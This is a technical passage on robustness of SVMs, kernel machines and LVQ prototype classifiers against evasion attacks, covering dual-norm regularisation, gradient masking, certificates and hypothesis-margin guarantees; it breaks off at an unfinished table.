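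A perturbation δ changes a linear machine's score, f(x) = v·x + b, by v·δ. If the attacker may use perturbations of size up to ε in some norm, the largest change she can cause is ε‖v‖\*. Here ‖v‖\* is the dual norm, defined as the largest value of v·δ over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ 1. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, while ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are duals of each other. Leaving aside limits on legal feature values, the smallest perturbation that takes x to the boundary therefore has size

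|f(x)| / ‖v‖\*.

Two machines with b = 0 have weights (3, 0, 0, 0) and (0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75). Both give the input (1, 1, 1, 1) a score of 3. An attacker who can only switch features off needs one change to bring the first machine's score to zero, and four changes for the second. The formula also gives 1 and 4 for the ℓ1 norm, but not for the other two norms.

| Norm that limits the attacker | Dual norm of the weights (concentrated / even) | Smallest perturbation (concentrated / even) |
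|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 3 / 0.75 | 1 / 4 |
| ℓ2 | 3 / 1.5 | 1 / 2 |
| ℓ∞ | 3 / 3 | 1 / 1 |

Spreading the weights quadruples the number of features that an attacker must change if she is trying to change as few as possible, but it makes no difference to an attacker who can shift every feature slightly.

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that SVM training already contains a defence of this type. Suppose an adversary can move the m training examples by δ₁, …, δₘ, as long as the sizes ‖δᵢ‖ add up to no more than c. A cautious designer would minimise the total loss in the worst case. The loss here is the hinge loss max(0, 1 − yᵢf(xᵢ)), which is the margin violation ξᵢ in the SVM's training objective. If no hyperplane separates the two classes, the worst case equals

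Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢf(xᵢ)) + c‖v‖\*.

Moving example i by δᵢ raises its loss by at most ‖v‖\*‖δᵢ‖, so the whole budget can raise the sum by at most c‖v‖\*. The adversary can reach this limit because the classes are not separable, which means that at least one example lies on the wrong side of any hyperplane the designer picks. That example's loss is already positive and grows in proportion to any further move in the wrong direction, so using the whole budget on it raises the sum by exactly c‖v‖\*.

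Guarding against bounded perturbations thus amounts to regularising the weights in the dual norm. For Euclidean perturbations the penalty is c‖v‖ rather than the ½‖v‖² of the usual SVM objective, but the two give the same solutions once the designer adjusts the constant. Xu and colleagues also suggest avoiding trial and error by setting c to the expected total disturbance, if the designer has an estimate of it.

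The theorem does not fully describe evasion. If a hyperplane separates the classes by a wide margin, a small budget may cause no loss, and the formula gives only an upper bound. More importantly, all the training examples share a single budget, whereas a spammer can change every email by the full amount. If each example has its own budget ε, the worst loss on example i is max(0, 1 − yᵢf(xᵢ) + ε‖v‖\*), and the total penalty can be up to m times larger. Xu and colleagues considered per-example budgets too pessimistic because they were mainly interested in accuracy on new data. A designer can use their theorem to choose which norm to penalise, but not to work out how large a penalty will stop a given attack.

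### An Android detector with even weights

*Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to a malware detector trained on the Drebin apps. The detector is a linear SVM whose features each record whether an app contains a particular item, such as a request for permission to send text messages. An attacker's effort grows with the number of features she changes, so the norm to control is the ℓ∞ norm of the weights, which is the largest absolute weight.

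Demontis and colleagues put a lower and an upper bound on every weight instead of adding a penalty. The training problem stays convex, so every local minimum is also a global one, and the designer can set tighter bounds for features that are easy to manipulate. They chose the bounds by cross-validation, scoring each candidate mainly on its accuracy and slightly on its detection rate under simulated attacks.

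The experiments used 30,000 training apps and the 10,000 most informative of more than a million features, and the results are averages over ten runs. Detection rates are for a threshold at which the detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of legitimate apps. An attacker with full knowledge of the model could cut the plain SVM's detection rate to 60 per cent by changing two features, but needed 15 changes to cut the bounded SVM's rate to the same level. The paper describes this as an improvement of about ten times, though the ratio is 7.5. The largest absolute weight was about 2.5 in the plain SVM and 0.5 in the bounded one.

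This protection reduced accuracy only slightly. The best model on unmodified malware was an average of 50 SVMs, each trained on a random 80 per cent of the examples and half of the features. It detected over 96 per cent of the malware, and the plain and bounded SVMs did only slightly worse. Averaging also evens out the weights, but less than the bounds do, and the largest weight was still about 1.

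Against the plain SVM, the attacker mostly added features, which is easy because Android apps can contain code that never runs. With the bounds, she mostly removed features instead, which is harder because she cannot remove permissions that the app needs, and hiding a suspicious function call may break the app or add other suspicious calls. The experiment changed only the feature values and did not build working apps, so making 15 changes may be harder in practice than it was in the experiment.

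No choice of weights helps once the attacker can change enough features. Demontis and colleagues found that heavily modified malware had almost the same feature values as legitimate apps, and they attributed this weakness to the features themselves. They also trained a bounded SVM only on features that an attacker cannot remove, those from the app's manifest (the file that declares its components and permissions), but this SVM was considerably worse at detecting unmodified malware.

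### Sparse and dense attacks

*Secure Kernel Machines against Evasion Attacks*, by Russu, Demontis and colleagues (2016), proposes a general rule for choosing the regulariser according to the attack. Russu's doctoral thesis, *Secure Machine Learning against Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2017), describes the experiments in detail and distinguishes two kinds of attack. Sparse attacks change a few features a lot and are limited in ℓ1 norm, while dense attacks change many features a little and are limited in ℓ2 norm. The rule is to use an ℓ∞ penalty against sparse attacks and the ordinary ℓ2 penalty against dense ones.

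One handwritten 9 from the thesis illustrates the difference. The attacker wanted the classifiers to label it an 8, which they do when the score is negative. After a sparse attack, the ordinary SVM's score was −0.19 and the ℓ∞ machine's was 1.1, so only the ordinary SVM failed. After a dense attack, the scores were 0.24 and −0.84, so only the ℓ∞ machine failed. Each machine was also more secure than the other over the whole test set against the attack its penalty suited.

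For spam and malicious PDF files, only sparse attacks make sense, because the attacker wants to change as few words or features as possible. Russu compared several penalties on 500 legitimate and 500 malicious examples of each type, using half for training and half for testing. The table describes the resulting weights. The evenness of the weights v is ‖v‖₁ / (n‖v‖∞), where n is the number of features. It is 25 per cent for the weights (3, 0, 0, 0) and 100 per cent for four equal weights.

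| Penalty | PDF: zero weights | PDF: evenness | Spam: zero weights | Spam: evenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 (ordinary SVM) | 0% | 47% | 0% | 37% |
| ℓ∞ | 0% | 100% | 4% | 96% |
| ℓ1 | 91% | 2% | 86% | 4% |
| Mix of ℓ1 and ℓ∞ | 69% | 29% | 12% | 88% |

The ℓ∞ machine was the most secure on both datasets, but it uses nearly every feature, which takes memory and computing time that a phone or a busy mail server may not have. An ℓ1 penalty leaves a small model that depends on a few features. Russu's mixed penalty is a compromise between the two. On the PDF files, it set more than two-thirds of the weights to zero, and the resulting machine was still more secure than the ordinary SVM, even though its weights were less even than the SVM's. According to the thesis, this is because the attacker could only increase feature values in the PDF files, while the evenness measure also counts weights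 that she could have exploited only by decreasing feature values.

Another idea was to penalise errors on legitimate and malicious examples differently, which moves the boundary away from one class. This helped linear machines only slightly, because the designer must also keep false alarms rare.

### Enclosing the legitimate data

Xu and colleagues extended their theorem to kernel machines, but the extension covers perturbations in the space the kernel defines, whereas an attacker changes the input itself. Russu points out that changing even one feature can alter nearly all of an input's kernel values, so a sparse perturbation in the input space may become dense in the kernel's space. He concludes that for nonlinear machines the choice of kernel matters more than the choice of penalty.

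The designer wants a boundary that encloses the legitimate data. Whether an RBF machine has one depends on the sign of the bias term b, which determines the label far from all support vectors. If b is negative, an attacker can evade the machine by moving a malicious input far from the training data. If b is positive, the machine labels such distant inputs malicious, so the attacker has to make the input resemble legitimate ones, which may be impossible without breaking the attack it carries. However, unusual legitimate inputs are then more likely to cause false alarms.

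Russu recommends the RBF kernel against dense attacks and the Laplacian kernel, exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖₁), against sparse ones. He also suggests unequal error costs and a smaller γ for malicious support vectors than for legitimate ones. The argument for these choices relies on an upper limit on how far a perturbation can lower the score:

Σ aᵢk(x, xᵢ)(1 − exp(−γ‖δ‖ₚᵖ)).

Here aᵢ is a support vector's weight, positive for malicious examples and negative for legitimate ones. The exponent p is 1 for the Laplacian kernel and 2 for the RBF kernel.

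This limit does not hold in general. Its derivation replaces each new kernel value with a smaller one, which is valid only where the weight is positive. For example, a Laplacian machine on a line could have γ = 0.5, a malicious support vector at 0 with weight 1, and a legitimate one at 4 with weight −1. Moving an input from 0 to 4 lowers its score by 1.73, while the formula gives a maximum decrease of 0.75. The recommendations may still be good, but they need support from experiments.

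The thesis tests them on PDF files, with 5,000 for training and 5,000 for testing. Laplacian machines with unequal error costs or separate values of γ withstood sparse attacks better than a plain Laplacian machine, and unequal costs worked best. This supports shaping the boundary around the legitimate data. The experiment included no RBF machine, so it does not show that a Laplacian kernel is better than an RBF kernel against sparse attacks. The spam experiments covered only linear machines.

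### Narrow kernels that hide the gradient

Russu's analysis supports a small γ, which makes the score smoother. Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, recommended a large γ instead. They attacked RBF machines by gradient descent, allowing 30 steps per input, and found that the success rate fell sharply once γ passed a certain level. The table gives their results for getting an MNIST 3 classified as a 4. Its last column is explained below.

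| γ | Accuracy on unmodified digits | Attacks that succeeded | Support vectors within reach of the other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.025 | 99.7% | 94.5% | 100% |
| 0.035 | 99.6% | 76.0% | 96.7% |
| 0.05 | 99.5% | 53.4% | 61.7% |
| 0.125 | 99.5% | 14.8% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 99.8% | 5.3% | 0.1% |

Accuracy hardly changed, so the narrow kernel looks like a free defence. A one-dimensional machine shows why it may be no defence at all. Put a support vector of each class at 0 and 4, so that

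f(x) = exp(−γx²) − exp(−γ(x − 4)²).

At x = 0 the slope is −8γ exp(−16γ), which is about −0.16 for γ = 0.1 and −2 × 10⁻¹³ for γ = 2. An attack whose steps are proportional to the slope moves toward the boundary when γ = 0.1 but hardly moves when γ = 2. But by symmetry the boundary is at x = 2 for every γ, so the smallest change that evades the machine is the same.

Rescaling the gradient to a fixed length, as Biggio and colleagues do, would make the attack in this example succeed. In more dimensions the gradient can also point the wrong way, as it did for the input (0, 3) in the earlier two-point example. Han and Rubinstein also rescaled their steps, so wrong directions probably caused many of the failures they recorded.

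Researchers call this gradient masking: a model's gradients mislead the attacker or tell her nothing, although a small successful perturbation exists. Han and Rubinstein's second attack provides direct evidence of it. In a machine with one score for each class, the attack lowers the ratio fᵢ/fⱼ, where fᵢ is the score of the current class and fⱼ that of the runner-up. The gradient of this ratio is

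(fⱼ∇fᵢ − fᵢ∇fⱼ) / fⱼ².

When fⱼ is positive but small, the second term dominates, and the attack mainly raises the runner-up's score instead of lowering the current one.

On ten-class MNIST with γ = 0.5, ordinary descent evaded the machine on about 24 per cent of inputs. The ratio attack succeeded on all inputs, with an average ℓ1 change of about 18, equivalent to turning 18 pixels from black to white. Linear SVMs, which are not considered robust, required slightly larger changes of 19 to 21 under the same attack. On USPS, another set of handwritten digits, the ratio attack raised the success rate from 38 to 71 per cent. The runner-up's score was negative in many USPS cases, and lowering the ratio no longer helps when that happens.

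The ratio attack does not work with two classes, because their scores are exact opposites and the ratio is always −1, so it cannot test the results in the table. In the two-point example, an easy alternative is to take the logarithm of each kernel value before subtracting. The gradient then points straight from one support vector to the other, whatever the value of γ.

Han and Rubinstein also propose a margin-like quantity to predict whether descent will succeed. It is the percentage of support vectors whose nearest support vector of the other class lies within 2/√γ, a rough measure of how far the kernel reaches. This percentage can be computed without running an attack, and in the table it falls along with the success rate. However, it can be far off. For attacks turning a 1 into a 0 on USPS with γ = 0.06, it was 98 per cent, but only 8 per cent of the attacks succeeded.

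This quantity measures whether the gradient carries information across the gap between the classes, not how wide the gap is. In the one-dimensional machine, the support vectors are 4 apart. The reach is 6.3 for γ = 0.1, which predicts a successful attack, and 1.4 for γ = 2, which predicts a failed one. Both predictions are right for simple descent, even though the boundary is 2 away from the starting point in both cases. A defender can use the percentage as a warning that a gradient test will be uninformative.

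### Certificates for curved boundaries

Gradient masking cannot inflate a certificate, since a certificate does not depend on any attack. A basic one for RBF machines follows from a lemma of Xu and colleagues, who relate distances in the input space to distances in the kernel's space. For the RBF kernel, a perturbation δ moves the input's image in that space by

√(2(1 − exp(−γ‖δ‖²))).

A kernel machine is linear in its feature space, with a weight vector of length W, where W² = Σ αᵢαⱼyᵢyⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ), summed over all pairs of support vectors. Moving an input x by a distance d in that space therefore changes the score f(x) by at most Wd, so the label cannot change as long as Wd is smaller than |f(x)|.

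Xu and colleagues conclude that robustness in the kernel's space brings robustness in the input space. The amount depends on γ. In the one-dimensional machine, starting from x = 0, the certificate covers changes of up to 1.49 for γ = 0.1 but only 0.38 for γ = 2. A narrow kernel thus weakens both the certificate and the attack, so a defender learns less about the model from either.

A sharper certificate uses the score's steepest slope near the input x instead of a single limit for the whole space. If the score f changes at a rate of at most L within distance R of x, no perturbation shorter than both R and |f(x)|/L can change the label. Matthias Hein and Maksym Andriushchenko published a local bound like this in 2017 and applied it to kernel machines.

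Francesco Ranzato and Marco Zanella verify SVMs with abstract interpretation, a technique from program analysis. The technique replaces a single input with a region and bounds each intermediate result. The simplest version uses intervals. For γ = 0.1 and x between −1 and 1, the first kernel value lies between 0.90 and 1 and the second between 0.08 and 0.41. The score is then at least 0.49, so no attack that changes x by up to 1 succeeds.

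| One-dimensional machine, starting from x = 0 | γ = 0.1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope at the start | −0.16 | −2 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Certificate from distance in the kernel's space | 1.49 | 0.38 |
| Certificate from the steepest nearby slope | 1.56 | 0.82 |
| Certificate from intervals | 2 | 2 |
| Smallest change that evades | 2 | 2 |

Intervals are exact here only because both kernel values reach their worst case at the same point. In the two-dimensional machine with support vectors at (0, 0) and (4, 0), suppose each coordinate of the input (0, 3) can change by up to r. The interval method uses 3 + r for the second coordinate when it computes the distance from (0, 0), but 3 − r when it computes the distance from (4, 0). The coordinate cannot take both values at once, so the method certifies only r < 0.8, although evasion requires r = 2. With hundreds of features and support vectors, such gaps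 can add up. More refined methods reduce them by tracking which results depend on the same feature, but need more computation.

### Adversarial training since 2025

Adversarial training minimises the loss on training examples after an adversary has changed each one to do the most damage. For a curved score, finding the worst change in the input space is itself a hard problem. Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, avoid it by moving each example in the kernel's space instead, by a distance of up to δ. They work with regression, where the model predicts a number y and the loss is the squared error. The worst case then has an exact formula,

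(|y − f(x)| + δW)²,

where W is again the length of the weight vector. Unlike in Xu and colleagues' theorem, each example has its own budget. Training consists of repeatedly solving an ordinary kernel regression problem, with new weights on the examples each time.

The formula also gives an upper limit on the training loss under small changes to the inputs, but the paper's table overstates how large those changes may be for the RBF kernel. The table prints δ instead of δ². With δ = 0.1 and γ = 1, the correct radius is about 0.07, but the printed formula gives 0.23.

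Ribeiro and colleagues then attacked the inputs of models trained on Abalone, a standard dataset for predicting the age of shellfish. The table shows R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average and negative for anything worse.

| Training method | No attack | ℓ2 attack, size 0.1 | ℓ∞ attack, size 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary kernel regression | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
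| Adversarial, input space (ℓ∞) | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.11 |
| Adversarial, kernel's space, δ = 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Adversarial, kernel's space, δ = 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

Adversarial training in the kernel's feature space protected better against input attacks than training on those attacks directly. Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that the input version is harder to optimise, which seems likely given that it barely improved on ordinary regression. A small δ hardly reduced accuracy, while a large one gave more protection against the ℓ∞ attack but reduced accuracy considerably. These are empirical results for regression, and the paper leaves classification to future work.

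Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, use an approximate method to train classifiers against input changes. They treat the score as linear around each training example, so the worst perturbation of size ε adds about ε‖∇f(xᵢ)‖\* to a logistic loss. Training minimises the ordinary loss plus this penalty and the usual regulariser. For a linear machine, the gradient is the weight vector v everywhere, so the penalty reduces to the dual norm of v, counted once for each example. For a kernel machine, the solution contains the kernel's gradients at the training examples as well as its values, which adds many coefficients.

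Adversarial training made kernel logistic regression, a kernel machine trained with the logistic loss, more robust to attacks but lowered its accuracy on unmodified images (clean accuracy). On FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, the adversarially trained machine with a Gaussian (RBF) kernel had the lowest clean accuracy of the 13 models compared.

Penalising the gradient at the training examples could favour machines with masked gradients as well as those with distant boundaries. The one-dimensional machine with γ = 2, for example, would incur almost no penalty at x = 0 because its slope there is nearly zero, although its boundary is no farther away than with γ = 0.1. A masked gradient can be distinguished from a distant boundary only with strong attacks or certificates.

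Yadav and colleagues also varied the kernel and found, like Han and Rubinstein, that narrower and less smooth kernels were more robust. To check for gradient masking, they added SPSA, a black-box attack that estimates the gradient from the scores of randomly shifted inputs. It exposed masking in one group of models, which approximate a Laplacian kernel with a limited number of random features. These models were much easier to evade with SPSA than with white-box attacks. They found no sign of masking in the full kernel machines.

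That check is weaker than it appears. Where a score is almost flat, comparing nearby inputs tells an attacker no more than the gradient does. All the attacks on images also used the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient is a weighted sum of differences between the gradients of the class scores. Han and Rubinstein had warned that following such differences can fail in the same way as ordinary descent, so they used a ratio instead. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that attacks tuned for neural networks may overestimate the robustness of kernel machines, but think this unlikely because they expect the loss surfaces to be smooth.

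Some of their own results should be checked with a more specialised attack. On KMNIST, a dataset of handwritten Japanese characters, they let the attacker change every pixel by up to 40/255. A Gaussian kernel machine trained with the logistic loss kept 73.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 16.2 per cent for an SVM and 12.5 per cent for kernel ridge regression, which uses the squared loss. All three compute the same kind of score with the same type of kernel. The logistic machine's boundary may be that much farther from the images, or its gradients may be less useful to an attacker. Running the ratio attack on all three machines would be an easy first test of these explanations.

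## The margin guarantee for prototype classifiers

Certifying a kernel machine requires a limit on how fast its score can change. A nearest prototype classifier is simpler to certify, because it already computes the distances to its prototypes, and half the difference between two of these distances is a certificate.

### Moving the input or moving the prototypes

The sample margin of an input is the distance from it to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently. This is the size of the smallest successful perturbation, so a defender would most like to know it. The hypothesis margin is the largest r such that, with the input fixed, every prototype can move any distance below r, each in its own direction, without changing the input's label.

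Crammer, Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues applied both kinds of margin to LVQ in 2002, in *Margin Analysis of the LVQ Algorithm*. Support vector machines use the first kind, and AdaBoost, a method that combines many weak classifiers, uses the second. Crammer and colleagues considered the sample margin more natural for LVQ, but found it hard to compute and unstable, because a small shift of the prototypes can change it dramatically.

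For example, if class A has a prototype at (0, 0.1) and class B has one at (0, −0.1), the boundary is the horizontal axis and the input (10, 1) has a sample margin of 1. Moving A's prototype right by 0.1 and B's left by 0.1 turns the boundary by 45 degrees. This raises the sample margin to 7.8, while the hypothesis margin only rises from 0.01 to 0.11. The hypothesis margin can never change by more than the prototypes move, so it is a much steadier quantity to train on.

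Crammer and colleagues derived an error bound from this margin that does not depend on the number of features but gets worse as the number of prototypes grows. They also showed that Kohonen's LVQ1 and LVQ2.1 rules approximate gradient descent on simple functions of the hypothesis margin, so LVQ users had in effect been enlarging this margin for years before anyone defined it for their models.

### The theorem and its proof

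In 2020 Saralajew and colleagues turned the hypothesis margin into a guarantee against evasion. Let d₁ be the distance from an input x to the nearest prototype overall, and d₂ the distance to the nearest prototype with a different label from that one. They proved that the hypothesis margin is

h = (d₂ − d₁) / 2,

and that no perturbation smaller than h changes the label. If the classifier labels x correctly, d₁ and d₂ are the same as the d⁺ and d⁻ of GLVQ.

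The guarantee follows from the triangle inequality. Let w be the nearest prototype and v any prototype with a different label. When an attacker adds a perturbation δ, the distance to w grows by at most ‖δ‖ and the distance to v shrinks by at most ‖δ‖:

d(x + δ, w) ≤ d₁ + ‖δ‖,

d(x + δ, v) ≥ d₂ − ‖δ‖.

If ‖δ‖ < h, then 2‖δ‖ < d₂ − d₁, so the first distance is still smaller than the second. The changed input is closer to w than to any prototype with a different label, so it keeps its label. Another prototype of w's class may now be the nearest, but it gives the same label. At ‖δ‖ = h the two distances can be equal, which counts as a success for the attacker.

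The same inequalities show that the label does not change if every prototype moves by less than h while the input stays fixed. This limit cannot be raised, because the label changes if all prototypes with w's label move slightly more than h straight away from x and all others move the same distance straight towards it.

Moving the input by δ has the same effect on the distances as moving every prototype by −δ. An attacker who changes the input can therefore only shift all the prototypes together, whereas the hypothesis margin allows each prototype to move in its own worst direction. As a result, the hypothesis margin can't be larger than the sample margin and is often smaller.

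Crammer and colleagues had stated both results for Euclidean distance. The 2020 theorem extends them to any seminorm, which is like a norm but may give nonzero vectors length zero. GMLVQ's ‖Ωx‖ is a seminorm because Ω may map some nonzero vectors to zero. The theorem also allows infinitely many prototypes, so it covers the flat subspaces of GTLVQ.

Voráček and Hein later showed that the only property of seminorms the proof needs is the triangle inequality, so the inputs do not have to be vectors. Their version also covers the ℓ0 case, because the number of features on which two inputs differ obeys the triangle inequality. Suppose a malware detector compares apps by counting the features on which they differ, and a malicious app differs from the nearest malicious prototype in 3 features and from the nearest legitimate one in 13. The margin is 5, so an attacker must change at least 5 features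 to evade detection.

The triangle inequality does not hold for the squared Euclidean distances that GLVQ normally trains on. Squaring does not change the labels, but anyone computing a certificate has to take the square roots first. For the earlier toy input with squared distances of 9 and 25, half the difference is 8, but the boundary is only 2 away.

### One margin, three distances to the boundary

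In this example, the input is at (0, 0) and a prototype of the wrong class is at (3, 0). The table compares three positions for the prototype of the correct class, all at distance 1 from the input.

| Correct prototype | d⁺ | d⁻ | Hypothesis margin | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1.26 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

In the first row, the input lies on the line between the two prototypes. A step to the right moves it directly away from the correct prototype and towards the wrong one, so both inequalities in the proof become equalities. The boundary is the vertical line through (1, 0), and the margin is exact.

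With the correct prototype at (0, 1), no single step can move the input directly towards the wrong prototype and directly away from the correct one. Moving right brings the input closer to the wrong prototype at the full rate, but hardly takes it away from the correct one at first. The attacker does best by compromising and moving to (1.2, −0.4), a distance of 1.26. In the third row, a step towards the wrong prototype initially brings the input closer to the correct one as well, and the attacker has to go twice as far as the certificate guarantees.

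The margin depends only on the distances d⁺ and d⁻, not on the angle between the directions from the input to the prototypes. For two prototypes and Euclidean distance, the true distance to the boundary is the margin multiplied by (d⁺ + d⁻) and divided by the distance between the prototypes. The certificate is therefore loosest when both prototypes are far from the input but close to each other.

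Saralajew and colleagues call the bound tight, meaning only that it is exact for some inputs, such as one that coincides with a prototype. It may be far too low for a typical input. Khan and colleagues restate the certificate in their 2026 paper with the correct formula, but they wrongly describe it as half the distance to the boundary, when the margin in the first row is the full distance.

### What the certificate costs

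To label an input, the classifier has to compute its distance to every prototype. The certificate then takes one subtraction, because a tester who wants to know whether an input is safe up to size ε only has to check whether

d⁻ − d⁺ > 2ε.

The certified robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that pass. A misclassified input fails automatically, since its d⁻ is smaller than its d⁺. (Its label is just as stable as any other, but there is no benefit in protecting a wrong label.)

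Certifying a neural network's prediction can take far longer than making it. Saralajew and colleagues compare GLVQ with randomised smoothing, which certifies a network with high probability by classifying many noisy copies of the input. On CIFAR-10, smoothing needed about 100,000 passes through the network and 15 seconds for one image. GLVQ certified all 10,000 test images in that time. A designer using GLVQ can therefore track certified accuracy throughout training, or compute the margin of every input in use and reject those whose margin is too small.

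### Training for a larger margin

A loss that rewards a large margin directly would be d⁺ − d⁻, which is −2h for a correctly labelled example. Machine learning researchers call this a triplet loss because it involves three points: the example, a prototype of its own class and a prototype of another. Training on it can be unstable, so GLVQ divides the difference by the sum of the two distances. With plain rather than squared distances, the GLVQ loss for a correctly labelled example is

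μ = −2h / (d⁺ + d⁻).

The pull on the correct prototype makes d⁺ smaller and the push on the wrong one makes d⁻ larger, and both increase the margin.

Dividing by d⁺ + d⁻ changes what training optimises. Suppose an example's distances go from d⁺ = 10 and d⁻ = 14 to d⁺ = 2 and d⁻ = 5. The loss improves from −0.17 to −0.43, but the margin shrinks from 2 to 1.5. Voráček and Hein object that, because of this rescaling, minimising the GLVQ loss is not the same as maximising robust accuracy.

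The alternative that Saralajew and colleagues tested is a clipped triplet loss,

max(0, d⁺ − d⁻ + 2ε).

The clipped loss is zero for every example that already has a certificate at size ε, so training concentrates on the rest. On MNIST with the ℓ∞ distance, the GLVQ loss gave higher certified accuracy at almost every perturbation size than clipped losses with ε set to 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, although clipping might seem the better choice for a designer who knows which ε matters.

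Saralajew and colleagues chose the clipped loss over the GLVQ loss for their GTLVQ model on MNIST and for two of three small tabular datasets. On the tabular data they also trained for larger perturbations than they tested. For a breast cancer dataset they set ε to 0.45 in the loss and certified at 0.3, where 92.7 per cent of the test cases had a certificate. That result comes from only 137 test cases and the best of several training runs. There is no general argument for preferring either loss, so a designer can try both and compare the certified accuracy on held-out data.

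Saralajew and colleagues advise against stopping the training of a prototype classifier when its accuracy on unmodified data levels off, as designers often do. In their MNIST run, the certified accuracy kept rising as long as the GLVQ loss was falling, even after this clean accuracy had levelled off. This can happen because clean accuracy depends only on whether d⁻ is larger than d⁺. An example with d⁺ = 3 and d⁻ = 3.1 is already classified correctly, so moving the distances to 2 and 5 leaves clean accuracy unchanged but increases the margin from 0.05 to 1.5, and stopping early gives up that increase. Saralajew and colleagues trained their image models for 1,000 passes through the data.

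The next table gives their MNIST results as percentages of test images. The empirical figures for the ℓ∞ model come from projected gradient descent (PGD), a gradient attack similar to that of Biggio and colleagues. Those for the Euclidean models come from Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches for small successful perturbations.

| Model and its distance | Perturbation size | Clean accuracy | Empirical robust accuracy | Certified robust accuracy |
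|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLVQ, ℓ∞ | ℓ∞, 0.1 | 96.3 | 93.6 | 93.3 |
| GLVQ, ℓ∞ | ℓ∞, 0.2 | 96.3 | 89.4 | 88.5 |
| GLVQ, ℓ∞ | ℓ∞, 0.3 | 96.3 | 83.6 | 79.4 |
| GLVQ, Euclidean | ℓ2, 1.58 | 95.8 | 67.6 | 34.4 |
| GTLVQ, Euclidean | ℓ2, 1.58 | 97.1 | 74.1 | 44.7 |

The certificate leaves little uncertainty for the ℓ∞ model. For the Euclidean GLVQ model, the figures from the attack and the certificate differ by 33 points because the certificate is loose, as Voráček and Hein later showed with an exact calculation that put the true figure at 67.1 per cent.

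The geometry of the two norms probably explains the difference. An ℓ∞ distance depends only on the pixel with the largest difference, and an attacker limited in ℓ∞ can change every pixel by the full amount. She can usually increase the largest difference from the correct prototype while reducing all the differences from the wrong one, which is the worst case in the proof. A Euclidean perturbation has a fixed total length, and she can use all of it for both aims only if the prototypes are arranged in a special way.

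### High accuracy without a margin

RSLVQ is the variant that computes class probabilities, and it learns by minimising cross-entropy, the standard loss for neural network classifiers. It misclassified 1.7 per cent of unmodified MNIST digits, fewer than GLVQ or GTLVQ. Under a PGD attack of ℓ∞ size 0.3, its error rose to 100 per cent.

GLVQ's error under the same attack was only 16.4 per cent. The comparison is not entirely fair, because that GLVQ model measured distances in ℓ∞, the norm of the attack, whereas RSLVQ uses Euclidean distance. The supplement to Saralajew and colleagues' paper also reports attacks on a Euclidean GLVQ model, which allow a better comparison. The table shows the empirical robust accuracy of all three models on MNIST, in per cent.

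| Attack | RSLVQ (Euclidean) | GLVQ (Euclidean) | GLVQ (ℓ∞) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.3 | 95.8 | 96.3 |
| ℓ2, 1.58 | 15.7 | 67.6 | not reported |
| ℓ∞, 0.1 | 6.0 | 81.6 | 93.6 |
| ℓ∞, 0.3 | 0.0 | 10.5 | 83.6 |

At an ℓ∞ perturbation size of 0.3, Euclidean GLVQ does almost as badly as RSLVQ, so the choice of distance accounts for most of the gap between GLVQ and RSLVQ at that size. At ℓ∞ size 0.1 and in the ℓ2 test, the two Euclidean models are more than 50 points apart, which the distance cannot explain. Model selection may explain part of this difference, because the researchers chose the number of RSLVQ prototypes to minimise clean error and the number of GLVQ prototypes to minimise certified error.

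Saralajew and colleagues attribute RSLVQ's weakness to the way it turns distances into probabilities, combined with the cross-entropy loss. With one prototype in each of two classes, the probability of the correct class is

1 / (1 + exp(−(d⁻² − d⁺²))).

If d⁺ is 5 and d⁻ is 5.66, the squared distances differ by 7 and the probability is 99.9 per cent. The cross-entropy is close to zero, so further training would barely separate the distances, even though the hypothesis margin is only 0.33. The GLVQ loss for the same example, with squared distances, is −0.12, far from its minimum of −1, so GLVQ would continue to enlarge the margin.

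The theorem does not apply directly to RSLVQ, which is not strictly a nearest prototype classifier, and Saralajew and colleagues list no certificate for it. The triangle inequality nevertheless provides one. If each class has K prototypes, those of a rival class can contribute at most K times as much as the nearest of them. Working this through the proof shows that no Euclidean perturbation smaller than

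h − ln K / (2(d⁺ + d⁻))

can change the label. For 128 prototypes per class and distances of 5 and 7, this reduces the certificate from 1 to 0.80. The rule for combining prototypes thus costs RSLVQ a little of its guarantee, but it would have a useful certificate if training produced large margins.

Later work supports the view that a probabilistic classifier can have robustness guarantees. In *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations*, Saralajew, Rana and colleagues (2024) prove such guarantees for a probabilistic prototype model and derive a loss that optimises them. The guarantees extend to shallow RBF classifiers, which, like RSLVQ, score an input by its closeness to learned centres.

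### Attacks in a different norm

The guarantee holds for perturbations measured with the classifier's own distance, which for GMLVQ is the length of Ωδ rather than δ. If the prototypes are in the embedding space of a deep network, the guarantee covers changes to the embedding but does not establish how large a change to the image is needed to cause them.

For ordinary norms, a general inequality by the mathematician Otto Hölder allows a conversion. Suppose the classifier uses the ℓp distance, the attacker's limit is in the ℓq norm, and inputs have n features. Any perturbation that changes the label then satisfies

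‖δ‖_q ≥ h if q ≤ p,

‖δ‖_q ≥ n^(1/q − 1/p) h if q > p,

where 1/∞ counts as 0. For MNIST's 784 pixels, the square root of n is 28, and a margin of 1 converts as follows.

| Classifier's distance | Guarantee in ℓ1 | Guarantee in ℓ2 | Guarantee in ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
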